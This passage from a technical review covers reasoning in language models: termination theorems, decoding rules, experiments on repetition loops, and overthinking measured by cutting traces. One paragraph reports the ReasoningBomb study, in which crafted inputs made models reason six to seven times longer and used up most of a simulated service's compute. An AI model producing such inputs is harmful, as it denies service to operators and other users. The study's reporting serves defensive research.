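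The problem does not arise if no hidden factor influences both the expert's actions and their results, because the model then has access to everything that matters to the expert's choice. It is also negligible if the observations reveal the hidden factor.

In a self-directed loop, only the question can fill that role, since no observations follow it. For 17 × 24 the question seems sufficient, because it fixes the answer and no expert has secret knowledge of it. The model lacks only the calculation. Yet many of the people whose writing it learned from had calculators, notes or earlier drafts, so a number in their text is evidence of work done elsewhere. A model that reads its own 78 in the same way trusts it more than it should. This argument is an analogy that the proof does not cover. Training on the model's own traces may also weaken the habit, so only measurements can show how strong it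 is in today's reasoning models. This includes the strength of the self-conditioning effect, a model's greater tendency to err once its own errors are in its context.

### New answers without new observations

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, give a formal account of reasoning without outside input, which they call the closed-world setting. Write x for the question, Y for the answer and sₜ for the question plus the first t tokens of the trace. From any such text, the model has a probability distribution over possible answers. Its entropy, H(Y | sₜ), is a measure of uncertainty that equals zero when one answer has all the probability. The information gain of a token is the drop in entropy it causes:

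Δₜ = H(Y | sₜ₋₁) − H(Y | sₜ).

In this account, the goal of reasoning is to minimize the final entropy. When an agent uses a tool, each observation comes from a distribution that depends on the true answer, so it can add new information. In the closed world, only the model's probability distribution over the answers can change.

Low entropy therefore does not guarantee a correct answer. A model that divides its probability equally between 408 and 418 has an entropy of one bit. If it moves all of it to 418, the wrong answer, the entropy falls to zero and the information gain is one bit. Kim and colleagues describe a related failure, silent divergence, in which a trace drifts away from the right answer while each step still looks consistent with the one before, so no contradiction appears to prompt a correction.

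They argue that written doubt can help, as in "Wait, is that correct?" Their proof assumes that whenever entropy is above a threshold η, the model writes such a doubt with probability at least ρ, and that each doubt lowers entropy by at least δ. The average number of steps until entropy falls to the threshold is then at most

(H₀ − η) / (ρδ),

where H₀ is the starting entropy. If a model starts at 2 bits, has a threshold of 0.1 bits, expresses doubt at one step in twenty and gains 0.1 bits each time, the limit is 380 steps.

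The result follows largely from the assumptions. They guarantee that every doubt is useful while uncertainty remains high, and the proof also assumes that no other step increases the entropy. This entropy is that of the model's own distribution, so the proof shows only that the model becomes certain. Kim and colleagues describe convergence toward the correct answer, which requires the further premise that the model becomes certain of the right answer.

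Their experiments support part of the argument. They cut failed traces from two Qwen models at various points, added a short expression of doubt and let the models continue. This recovered around 15 percent of the failures. When the cut came 90 percent of the way through, continuations without the added doubt almost never recovered. However, when four reasoning models corrected themselves out of doubt alone, on average only 24 percent of these corrections came in traces that were wrong. An automated judge, GPT-5, made these classifications.

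Self-written steps add no new observations, but they can let a model compute answers it otherwise could not. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed number of layers. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) compares them to logic circuits of limited depth. A longer input gives a transformer more to process in parallel, but no more sequential stages in which to process it.

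Some problems seem to need many steps in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, cite proofs that a standard transformer answering immediately cannot simulate every finite-state machine or determine whether two points in a network are connected. A finite-state machine moves among a fixed set of states as it reads symbols one at a time. Tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long list of swaps is a problem of this type. If a model writes down the ball's position after each swap, it needs only that position and the next swap to work out the new one. Each token it writes gives it another pass through all its layers, with the previous result available as input.

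The gain depends on how many tokens the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that if this number can grow polynomially with input length, transformers of a certain design solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Hanna and Corrado's first result, that an optimal policy answers without thinking, is therefore limited in practice, because for some problems no transformer of fixed depth can carry out that policy.

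These theorems prove that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Small error rates in the written steps also still compound over a long trace.

### When a run is certain to end

In Kolaitis and Sengupta's formal definition, the number of reasoning tokens is a fixed function of the input length. A model in a self-directed loop has no preset number of tokens and stops only when the decoding rule selects the end token.

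Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, give the exact condition under which this is certain to happen. Let pₜ be the probability of the end token at step t in runs that have not ended earlier. The fraction of runs still going after n steps is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

This product shrinks to zero if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is infinite or if any pₜ equals 1. Otherwise some runs never end, even if every pₜ is above zero.

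| End probability at step t | Still running after 1,000 tokens | Never end | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | None | 1,000 tokens |
| 1/(t+1) | 0.1% | None | Infinite |
| 1/(t+1)² | 50% | Half | Infinite |
| 0 | 100% | All | Infinite |

In the third row, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only about 0.645. The fraction of runs still going after n steps is (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which is 3/4, 2/3 and 5/8 after the first three steps and approaches one half. The second row shows that even a run that is certain to end can have an infinite average length, because the rare long runs are so long.

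Du and colleagues also prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is certain to end its text under plain sampling, where each token is drawn with the probability the model gives it. Because the vocabulary is finite, the vectors that enter the network are bounded. The layers keep them bounded however long the text becomes, so the token scores are bounded too. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, therefore gives the end token at least some fixed positive probability at every step. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) presents the general test behind this argument. The text is certain to end if the end probability has a lower bound that depends only on the length of the text and the sum of these bounds over all lengths is infinite.

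Recurrent networks, an older design, carry a memory from token to token, and in some of them this memory can grow without limit. Du and colleagues construct one in which a run that reaches step t ends there with probability 1/(eᵗ + 1). This probability is always positive, but it shrinks so fast that about 30 percent of runs never end.

The guarantee for transformers is weak in practice because the minimum probability can be tiny. If the end token had a one-in-a-billion probability at every step, a run would last a billion tokens on average. The proof also requires every token to have a positive probability, so it does not cover models whose output function can assign exact zeros. On a real computer, a small enough probability also rounds to zero.

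### Decoding rules that exclude the end token

Most decoding rules, including greedy decoding and beam search, exclude some tokens. Top-k sampling chooses among the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling chooses among the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, call such rules incomplete. They call a model consistent if texts sampled from its full distribution end with probability 1, and a decoding rule consistent with that model if the texts it produces do too.

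Du and colleagues give a small example in which the decoding method determines whether the text ends. The text starts with the letter *a*. After an *a*, the next token is another *a* with probability 0.7, a *b* with probability 0.2 and the end token with probability 0.1. After a *b*, it is another *b* with probability 0.9 and the end token with probability 0.1. Under plain sampling, each step has a 10 percent chance of ending the text, so it ends with probability 1. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it writes *a* forever.

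Welleck and colleagues prove that this can happen with any incomplete rule that picks from the likeliest tokens, even if it leaves out only one. Their theorem states that there is a consistent model from which such a rule produces an infinite text with probability one. The proof builds the model:

1. The network keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, so the end token always has at least a fixed minimum probability. The model is therefore consistent.
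2. One part of the internal state contains only positive values. Every ordinary token multiplies these by positive weights, while the end token multiplies them by negative ones.
3. Ordinary tokens therefore always receive positive scores and the end token always a negative one, which places it last at every step.
4. A rule that leaves out at least the lowest-ranked token can never select it.

The theorem shows only that such a model exists. To test whether trained models behave this way, Welleck and colleagues trained recurrent networks on Wikipedia text and counted continuations of at least 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training example. Under greedy decoding, one type of network reached this length in 12.4 percent of cases and a more advanced type in 1.5 percent. Neither did so under plain sampling. GPT-2, a small OpenAI transformer from 2019, reached a shorter limit of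 500 tokens in 37.9 percent of greedy continuations. A finite test cannot prove that a continuation is infinite, so some of these might have ended later.

One remedy is to always include the end token among the decoding candidates. With top-k or nucleus sampling, the end token then has at least the probability the model gave it, so the guarantee for plain sampling also applies. The text may still repeat itself for a long time before it ends. The remedy does not help greedy decoding, which would still choose the most likely candidate.

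### Models built to end

The other remedy changes the model. Welleck and colleagues' self-terminating model calculates the end probability as

pₜ = 1 − (a product of one factor per step so far),

where no factor can exceed 1 − ε and ε is a small constant. Each new factor makes the product smaller, so the end probability can only rise, and it approaches 1. Once it passes one half, no other token can be likelier and greedy decoding must stop. With the value Welleck and colleagues used for GPT-2, ε = 0.0025, this happens after about 277 tokens at the latest. In their test no continuation reached 500.

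The guarantee of termination made GPT-2 worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 20.9 to 27.3. *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2022) explains why with the sentences "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." A good model gives the end token a substantial probability after "boy" and a much lower one after the comma, which is impossible if that probability can only rise.

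Their version lets the probability go up and down above a rising minimum. At step t it is

pₜ = (1 − λₜ)(1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ) + λₜ,

where λₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from the text. When λₜ is close to 0, the end probability is close to the minimum, 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. When λₜ is close to 1, so is the end probability. With ε = 0.00001 the minimum after five tokens is only 0.00005, which leaves ample room for a drop after the comma. But the minimum still approaches 1, so Choi and colleagues could prove that greedy decoding, top-k sampling, nucleus sampling and beam search all produce finite texts.

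This version avoided the loss of accuracy. With ε = 0.00001, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 20.69, compared with 20.72 for the ordinary model. However, at this setting the minimum does not pass one half until about 69,000 tokens, but GPT-2 can process only 1,024. The share of greedy continuations longer than 1,000 tokens was 23 percent, compared with 27 percent for the ordinary model, but this difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. With ε = 0.0005, the share fell to 7 percent, but perplexity rose to 21.63. Choi and colleagues warn that setting ε too high makes texts end too early.

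Under plain sampling, the same minimum has a much stronger effect because the small chances of ending at each step add up. At most a fraction (1 − ε)ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ᐟ² of runs can continue past n tokens. With ε = 0.00001, at least half would end within 372 tokens, whatever the question. That may suit Wikipedia sentences, but today's reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. For them, either construction would act as a built-in, gradual token cap that does not adjust to the difficulty of the problem.

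### Current models and the right time to stop

Recent models still sometimes fail to stop. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, that never wrote the end-of-reasoning marker on a noticeable fraction of prompts. Without a limit on reasoning, they filled their context and scored close to zero on benchmarks, so the evaluators forced them to stop reasoning after 32,000 tokens. Larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably. The evaluators had no definite explanation, but suspected that the small models had received too little reinforcement learning on their own output.

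These observations are consistent with the theorem that transformers terminate under plain sampling. If the end-of-sequence token had a probability of one in a million at every step, about 97 percent of runs would still be unfinished after 32,000 tokens. A decoding rule that excluded the end token would leave almost the same number unfinished, so a count of unfinished runs cannot distinguish the two cases. To tell them apart, one needs to know the decoding rule and the probability of the end token along the trace.

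The theorems assume that nothing follows the end token. A reasoning model, however, uses one marker to end its trace and another token to end the whole response, so text follows the first. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) examines methods that insert the first marker early to use fewer tokens. The models often continued reasoning in the answer section, corrected themselves there, and later produced the marker again. Increasing later tokens' attention to the inserted marker reduced this behavior. Even if a run provably reaches the marker, the model may therefore keep reasoning after it.

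The termination theorems also do not depend on the answer. A process that ends with probability 0.001 at every token is certain to halt, but if the solution takes 200 tokens, about 18 percent of runs end too soon. Half of all runs continue past 693 tokens, regardless of what they have already found. The thought MDP includes a rule to stop when another thought would add less value than the delay would remove. Applying this rule requires the value v(s, τ), here the chance of success from the current text, which a self-directed run does not provide.

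In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) trained the end-of-reasoning token of Qwen3-4B on a substitute signal that they could read from finished traces, namely whether the answer had stopped changing. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the trained model wrote 40 percent fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

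## Experiments on reasoning that repeats without ending

The proofs about termination don't show how often real models fail to stop. In one common failure, the model starts repeating a sentence or a short argument and continues until it reaches the token cap.

### How often open models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 problems of AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Each model wrote 20 responses to every problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a cap of 30,000 tokens. A response counted as looping if any 30-token string appeared in it at least 20 times.

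Most of the nine models were distilled, meaning that developers trained each one (the student) on traces written by a stronger model (the teacher). The teacher was DeepSeek-R1 for the R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B for the OpenThinker3 models. The table shows the percentage of responses that loop at temperature 0 under the main definition and two alternatives.

| Model | 30 tokens, 20 times | 30 tokens, 60 times | 10 tokens, 10 times |
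|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76 | 72 | 89 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49 | 41 | 74 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37 | 22 | 64 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30 | 27 | 84 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10 | 9 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 3 | 49 |

The loosest definition is of little use. Pipis and colleagues read the responses that only this definition caught, and nearly all were harmless, such as a solution that used the same formula many times. The main definition detects repetition but not whether it ends, so it can also count a model that repeats a sentence 20 times and then moves on. This may partly explain why the figure for the 32B Qwen model drops by 15 points when the requirement rises to 60 repetitions. The 30,000-token cap may also contribute, since a passage longer than 500 tokens cannot appear 60 times within it.

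Within each family, the larger model loops less. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops 30 percent of the time, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, loops 4 percent of the time. This gap is more informative, because a student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop equally often. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute most of the looping to errors in learning, meaning systematic differences between the probabilities in the training traces and those the student learns.

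Models also tended to loop more on harder problems. The researchers ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8 and compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 percent of its responses to the hard problems and 13 percent of those to the easy ones. Only Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on the easy problems. They often found and presented the answer but failed to stop, repeating lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they reached the cap. They got to that point more often on easy problems.

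### A step that is easy to learn and leads nowhere

One AIME problem pairs twelve letters at random, puts each pair in alphabetical order to make a two-letter word, and asks for the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly. It then wrote that each word is its two letters in order, and kept restating this until it ran out of tokens. A model can always restate a fact, but the next step in this problem requires the idea that no pair may consist of two letters after G. Pipis and colleagues cut the trace where the final loop began and had both this student model and its teacher continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, which judged the results, found a useful idea in 34 of the teacher's continuations and in one of the student's.

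Their Proposition 3.1 shows how imitation alone can produce this preference for the easy step. Suppose a teacher meets n kinds of situation equally often, each with its own correct next step. The teacher takes the correct step with probability 1 − p, and otherwise takes an easy repeating step that is the same in every situation. Suppose also that the student cannot tell the situations apart, so it has to use one set of probabilities for all of them. Training by maximum likelihood, which adjusts the student to give high probability to the teacher's steps, leads it to match the teacher's overall frequencies. These are p for the repeating step and (1 − p)/n for each correct one.

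If p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher makes progress 70 percent of the time. Each of the five steps that make progress is correct in only a fifth of the situations, so it accounts for 0.7/5, or 14 percent, of the teacher's choices overall. The student therefore assigns probability 0.3 to the repeating step and 0.14 to each of the others. Under greedy decoding, the student would always repeat, although the teacher would always make progress.

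The student's predictions are correct by the standard of its training. If it lowered the probability of repetition to 0.1 and raised that of each other step to 0.18, its average prediction error (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's choice) would rise from 1.74 to 1.89. Repetition becomes the most likely step when n exceeds (1 − p)/p, which takes three confusable steps if p = 0.3 and ten if p = 0.1.

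Pipis and colleagues then used a small star-shaped maze to test whether a trained network behaves this way. A start node leads to a hub, and five spokes run from the hub to dead ends, one of which is the goal. Each training example lists the connections in random order under random labels, names the start and the goal, and then gives a walk. At every node, the walk moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

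The only hard step in this task is choosing the right spoke at the hub, which requires tracing the route back from the goal through the shuffled list. Jumping back only requires copying the start label, and each spoke has just one way forward. When the spokes were four steps long, a transformer with about 85 million parameters failed to learn which spoke to choose. Under greedy decoding, it went back and forth between the start and the hub and reached the goal in 5.5 percent of tests, compared with the 20 percent expected from picking a spoke at random. When the spokes were two steps long, the network learned to choose correctly and stopped looping.

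The short maze also allowed a direct test of size. With a larger set of labels, which made the task somewhat harder, a 12-layer network never jumped from hub to start under greedy decoding. A 2-layer network did so about 10 times per run and a 1-layer network about 53 times. On the long spokes, however, capacity was not the obstacle. The 12-layer network was large enough to represent the solution, but training did not find it. (After a reader reported a padding error in the first version of these maze experiments, Pipis and colleagues retrained the networks, and the main conclusions held.)

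### Small errors that persist

Loops can also arise where no step is hard. In another version of the maze, the walk picks a spoke at random, follows it to the end, and returns to the start if it has not found the goal. The ideal student gives each spoke a probability of 0.2. The trained network's probabilities were typically within 0.05 of that, but it kept favouring the same spokes. Its top choice stayed the same in 80 percent of consecutive visits to the start. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable option, so this slight bias was enough to make the network repeat its choices. It visited its favoured spoke about 12 times per run on average and found the goal in only 44 percent of tests.

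The network's bias toward certain spokes was already present in the probabilities it had learned. The bias cannot come only from each visit to a spoke making the next visit more likely, because the second-ranked spoke also kept its rank in 60 percent of cases, and greedy decoding never selects the second-ranked option.

A similar pattern appears in a trace about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, made an error, reached a contradiction and started again, repeating the same error several times. When the models continued from the first contradiction at temperature 0.7, the teacher corrected the error in all 50 continuations and the student in 19. Later in the trace, the student got stuck in another loop, and the teacher, continuing greedily from the same text, also got stuck in all five attempts. By then the context held a long stretch of the student's repetition,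 so a bad enough trace can apparently trap a model that would not have written it.

Once a loop has started, it tends to strengthen. In both traces, the probability of the most likely next token climbed toward 1 as the repetition continued. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the maze by changing one training walk in a thousand so that it moved back and forth endlessly between start and hub. At temperature 0.2, the average number of jumps from hub to start rose from 6 to 34, and accuracy fell from 20 to 10 percent. Such walks are too rare to affect the model's predictions at the beginning of a run. After several jumps, though, the text so far looks much more like one of them than like an ordinary walk, so another jump becomes the best prediction. This is a simple form of the self-conditioning effect and resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model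 treats its own output as evidence about the kind of text it is continuing.

### Why a higher temperature hides the fault

Developers usually recommend running reasoning models at a fairly high temperature, where looping becomes rare. The student in Proposition 3.1 illustrates the effect of raising the temperature. At the hub, it assigns a probability of 0.3 to the jump and 0.14 to each spoke.

| Temperature | Chance of jumping back at the hub | Average jumps before leaving the hub | Share of departures along the right spoke |
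|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Endless | None |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9.0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.9 | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 | 20% |

Raising the temperature gets the student out of the loop but doesn't change the last column. The five spokes remain equally probable at any temperature, so the student can still only guess which one to take. In the actual experiment, the network's accuracy on the long spokes also rose only to about the 20 percent expected from guessing.

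Guessing works better if the model can try again. When Pipis and colleagues added wrong turns and recoveries to the training walks, accuracy at temperature 1 reached 72 percent, but the average run took 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Similarly, among real models, the OpenThinker3 students rarely loop at high temperatures but still write much longer responses than their teacher.

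Sampling at a positive temperature is an adequate remedy for looping when the learned probabilities are almost right. In the maze without a hard choice, every positive temperature tested raised accuracy from 44 to about 99 percent, and at temperature 1 the runs were as short as the teacher's.

### LoopBench

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a benchmark of seven tasks that tend to cause loops, with 100 items for each task. Three of the tasks are long calculations, such as extracting a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four require the model to keep track of many interlocking conditions, as in the Tower of Hanoi or puzzles about who is lying. The model is told to show every intermediate step.

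They distinguish two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, a digit or group of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens in total. In a statement loop, one or more whole sentences keep recurring. At temperature 0.6, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B fell into numerical loops on 19 percent of the items and statement loops on 37 percent. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, fell into numerical loops on 18 percent and had no statement loops. Statement loops come mostly with training to reason at length, while numerical loops are a general weakness of language models.

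Duan and colleagues also tested closed models with their default decoding settings. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7 percent of LoopBench items, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3 percent, DeepSeek-Reasoner on 12.3 percent, Qwen-Plus on 15.1 percent, Doubao-Seed-1.6 on 16.1 percent and MiMo-V2-Flash on 23.4 percent. Nearly all of these loops were numerical. The same models almost never looped on AIME problems or graduate-level science questions, so the LoopBench rates reflect a stress test rather than everyday use. All six models date from 2025, and the best current models are much stronger.

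Some of the items are also flawed. One example asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, which would be a numerical loop under a tokenizer that gives each digit its own token. Another asks the model to write out a route across a four-dimensional grid from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9). Each move changes one coordinate by 1, and the route must avoid every point between the two ends whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. No such route exists, because the sum changes by only 1 at a time and every route would have to pass through a forbidden point with sum 3. If many items are like these, part of the measured looping comes from correct answers and impossible requests.

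### Inside a loop

Duan and colleagues studied two open models, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, as their reasoning fell into loops. The entropy of the next token varies widely in normal reasoning but drops almost to zero when the repetition starts, which means the model is practically certain of the next token even though it is no closer to an answer. The hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token on the way to its output, also become nearly identical when the same word recurs in successive rounds of a loop.

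Meaning starts to repeat before the words do. The researchers averaged the hidden states over each sentence and grouped similar sentences into 200 clusters. The trace was already cycling through the same few clusters before any sentence recurred word for word. The sentences at this stage mostly expressed doubt or began a new attempt, and many opened with "Wait", "But" or "Maybe". Kim and colleagues found that written doubt sometimes rescues a failing trace, but here it mostly led back to the same ideas.

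Duan and colleagues propose that loops last because of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Most of the weight goes to the very beginning of the text and to the most recent stretch, which gives a V-shaped curve. Once the recent stretch contains only copies of one passage, the model draws mainly on those copies, which makes another copy more likely. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational because they did not alter the attention pattern to see whether the loops would stop.

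The early signs can serve as a warning. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to score the hidden state of each sentence for its resemblance to looping text. If xᵢ is the score of sentence i and r is the average score in normal traces, a running total

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

grows only when scores stay above normal. An alarm goes off when the total remains over a threshold for several sentences in a row. Across eight models, this caught 64 to 76 percent of statement loops before the text began to repeat, on average 36 to 51 sentences in advance. It also raised false alarms in 24 to 34 percent of normal traces.

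That error rate limits the detector's practical use, because loops are much rarer in ordinary use than in the test set, where about half of the traces contained them. If 5 percent of 1,000 traces looped, a detector that caught 74 percent of these and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the rest would raise 37 correct alarms and 285 false ones. The harm done by false alarms depends on the response to them. Duan and colleagues inserted a short instruction to conclude and give the answer. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 88 percent of the looping traces then finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens if the instruction came early, compared with 80 percent if it came after the repetition had started. They did not measure whether the answers were right.

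### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found less looping in larger models, while Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between looping and model size. Most of the apparent conflict disappears when LoopBench results are separated by model family and type of loop. The table gives the percentages at temperature 0.6.

| Family | Size | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
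|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7B | 17.1 | 44.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 14B | 19.1 | 37.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32B | 14.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 | 14B | 22.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3 | 32B | 26.4 | 4.3 |

Statement loops become rarer as models get larger in both families, as Pipis and colleagues would predict. Numerical loops don't decline, and in the Qwen3 family they become more common. Counting the two types together therefore hides much of the effect of size.

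Comparing models across families further obscures the effect of size on looping. At 7 or 8 billion parameters, total loop rates range from 15 percent for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B to 62 percent for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Differences in training evidently affect loop rates more than size does, so a comparison that mixes families will show little correlation between size and looping.

The choice of tasks therefore explains much of the disagreement. Numerical loops are rare on AIME because its answers are whole numbers below 1,000 and solutions seldom need long strings of digits. It is unclear why these loops increase with model size in Qwen3. A larger model may be more likely to write out hundreds of digits as instructed, and the flawed square-root item suggests that some of those digits may be correct.

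Differences in how looping is defined explain less, because in the AIME tests the larger model of a family looped less under every definition that Pipis and colleagues tried. But the definition greatly changed the measured rates of looping and some comparisons between families. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped less often than R1-Distill-Qwen-7B under the main definition but more often under the loosest one.

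Decoding settings also affect how often models loop, but not the trends with model size. In the R1-Distill-Qwen family, the total looping rate falls with size at all three temperatures that Duan and colleagues used, from 92 to 67 percent at 0.1, from 62 to 50 percent at 0.6 and from 19 to 14 percent at 1.0. Numerical loops in Qwen3 increase with size at all three temperatures. Duan and colleagues also applied a mild repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. The penalty may help explain why they found R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looping on only 17 percent of the 2025 AIME problems at temperature 0.1, whereas Pipis and colleagues measured 49 percent over two years of problems at temperature 0.

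### Models of late 2026

The best recent evidence on how model size affects looping comes from *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on six open models for Arabic and English from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi and its partners. The models range from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters and went through nearly the same training, although the smallest started from a model trained on much less text. The developers gave each model 3,061 prompts, mostly mathematics, code and chat, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. They counted a response as looping if a passage repeated at least four times in a row and the repetition covered at least 60 characters. The table gives the percentage of looping responses after three stages of training.

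| Model | After fine-tuning on examples | After training against loops | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 31.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 3.7B | 15.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 7B | 14.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 32B | 6.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 36B (about 5B active) | 9.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 375B (about 24B active) | 5.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

After fine-tuning, larger models loop less, except that the 36B model loops more than the 32B. But the 36B model uses only about 5 billion parameters per token, and its rate is closer to that of the smaller models. In the final models, looping no longer decreases with size, and the smallest model loops least.

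The intermediate training stage, final token preference optimization, targets the point where a loop begins. The developers had each model generate text at low temperature, found the token that started the first repetition, and collected plausible alternatives from the model's predictions at that point. They then adjusted the weights so that these alternatives became more likely than the token that started the loop, while a penalty kept all other token scores close to their old values. About 11,000 such examples per model were enough. Subsequent reinforcement learning, which gave little or no reward for unfinished answers, reduced looping further.

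Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* had introduced this use of the method a few months earlier. With it, the company cut looping in Qwen3.5-4B from 22.9 to 1 percent under greedy decoding, and in an early version of its own 2.6B model from 10.2 to 1.4 percent. Other kinds of training can also reduce looping. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports that looping in a 1.2B model fell from 15 percent after fine-tuning to 4.3 percent after training on preferred and rejected answers, and to 0.4 percent after reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning does not always reduce looping. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had received a small amount of it, looped as often as Phi-4-reasoning in the AIME tests.

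Training against loops also changed the effect of temperature. Before the training, the 7B Jais model looped in 18.8 percent of responses at temperature 0.1 and 7.7 percent at 0.6. Afterwards it looped in fewer than 2 percent at every temperature, and slightly more often at the higher ones. Liquid AI found that its repaired models scored best with nearly greedy decoding and lost accuracy toward temperature 1. For these models, then, a high temperature had helped mainly by letting them escape loops, and this benefit had hidden a loss of accuracy.

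It is less certain how well the repair works on prompts unlike those tested. *Jais 3* takes its test and training prompts from the same public collections, though without overlap. These collections contain few requests for hundreds of digits, so a low rate of repetition on the test prompts does not imply a low rate on LoopBench.

### Getting nowhere without repeating a word

Requests for long lists of facts can also cause loops. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Google's Gemma 4 models for lists such as the 88 constellations, at temperature 0.7. The smallest model, answering without a reasoning trace, looped in seven of eight runs on the constellation prompt. In one run, its first 47 entries were mostly right, but it then gave "Volans" for every remaining entry while numbering them correctly to 88. The larger 31B model also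 looped when asked for the episodes of the television series *The Wire*, in five of eight runs with reasoning switched on and in none with it off.

A strong repetition penalty can also cause failures. With a penalty of 1.3, one Gemma model ran to the token cap in 22 of 30 attempts at writing a Rust program, and its code became progressively more garbled. In one case it invented a command called "writable!" because the penalty counted against reusing the real one, "writeln!". A penalty of 1.15 did not harm the code.

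Lazaridis and colleagues instead edited a small number of each model's internal components. On prompts and random seeds not used to choose the edits, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 runs. When the researchers allowed longer responses, however, the 26B and 31B models often generated thousands of tokens correcting and rephrasing the same fact, which they apparently could not recall, without ever settling on it. Such a run is as unproductive as a verbatim loop, but a detector that looks for repeated strings can miss it, so a model with a low loop rate may still fail to finish.

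Outsiders can also write inputs that greatly prolong a model's reasoning. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such inputs on ten models, three of them commercial, and the models produced six to seven times as many tokens as they did for ordinary questions. In a simulated service with a cap of 32,000 tokens per response, these inputs made up a tenth of the traffic but took 64 percent of the computing time, which roughly halved the number of ordinary requests the service could handle.

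## Experiments on stopping too late or too early

Harmful overthinking occurs when a model reaches the right answer but keeps reasoning and finishes with a wrong one. Premature stopping occurs when it ends its reasoning, or drops a promising line of it, before reaching the answer. To detect either one, researchers have to find out what the model would have answered earlier in the trace.

### The prefix test

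Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, did this by cutting each trace at successive points and making the model answer from each part. Their prefix test has three steps:

1. The model writes a complete trace, and code splits it at the line breaks into N steps.
2. For every i from 0 to N, code takes the first i steps and adds the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", followed by the opening of an answer box. The model fills in the box.
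3. A small separate model extracts the answer, and code compares it with the answer key.

The first correct prefix is the shortest one from which the model answers correctly. Anything the model writes after that point counts as overthinking, which is verbose if the final answer is still right and harmful if it is wrong. The harmful overthinking rate is the share of all questions on which the model had a correct prefix but ended with a wrong answer.

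Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing 340 and 68 and adding them to get 408, then rechecks the sum and changes its answer to 418. Its forced answers might be 400 with no reasoning, 408 after the two products and again after the sum, and 418 at the end. The first correct prefix ends with the two products, before the trace states an answer. The overthinking is harmful because it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. If the model had rechecked the sum and kept 408, the overthinking would have been verbose instead.

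### Accuracy with an ideal stop

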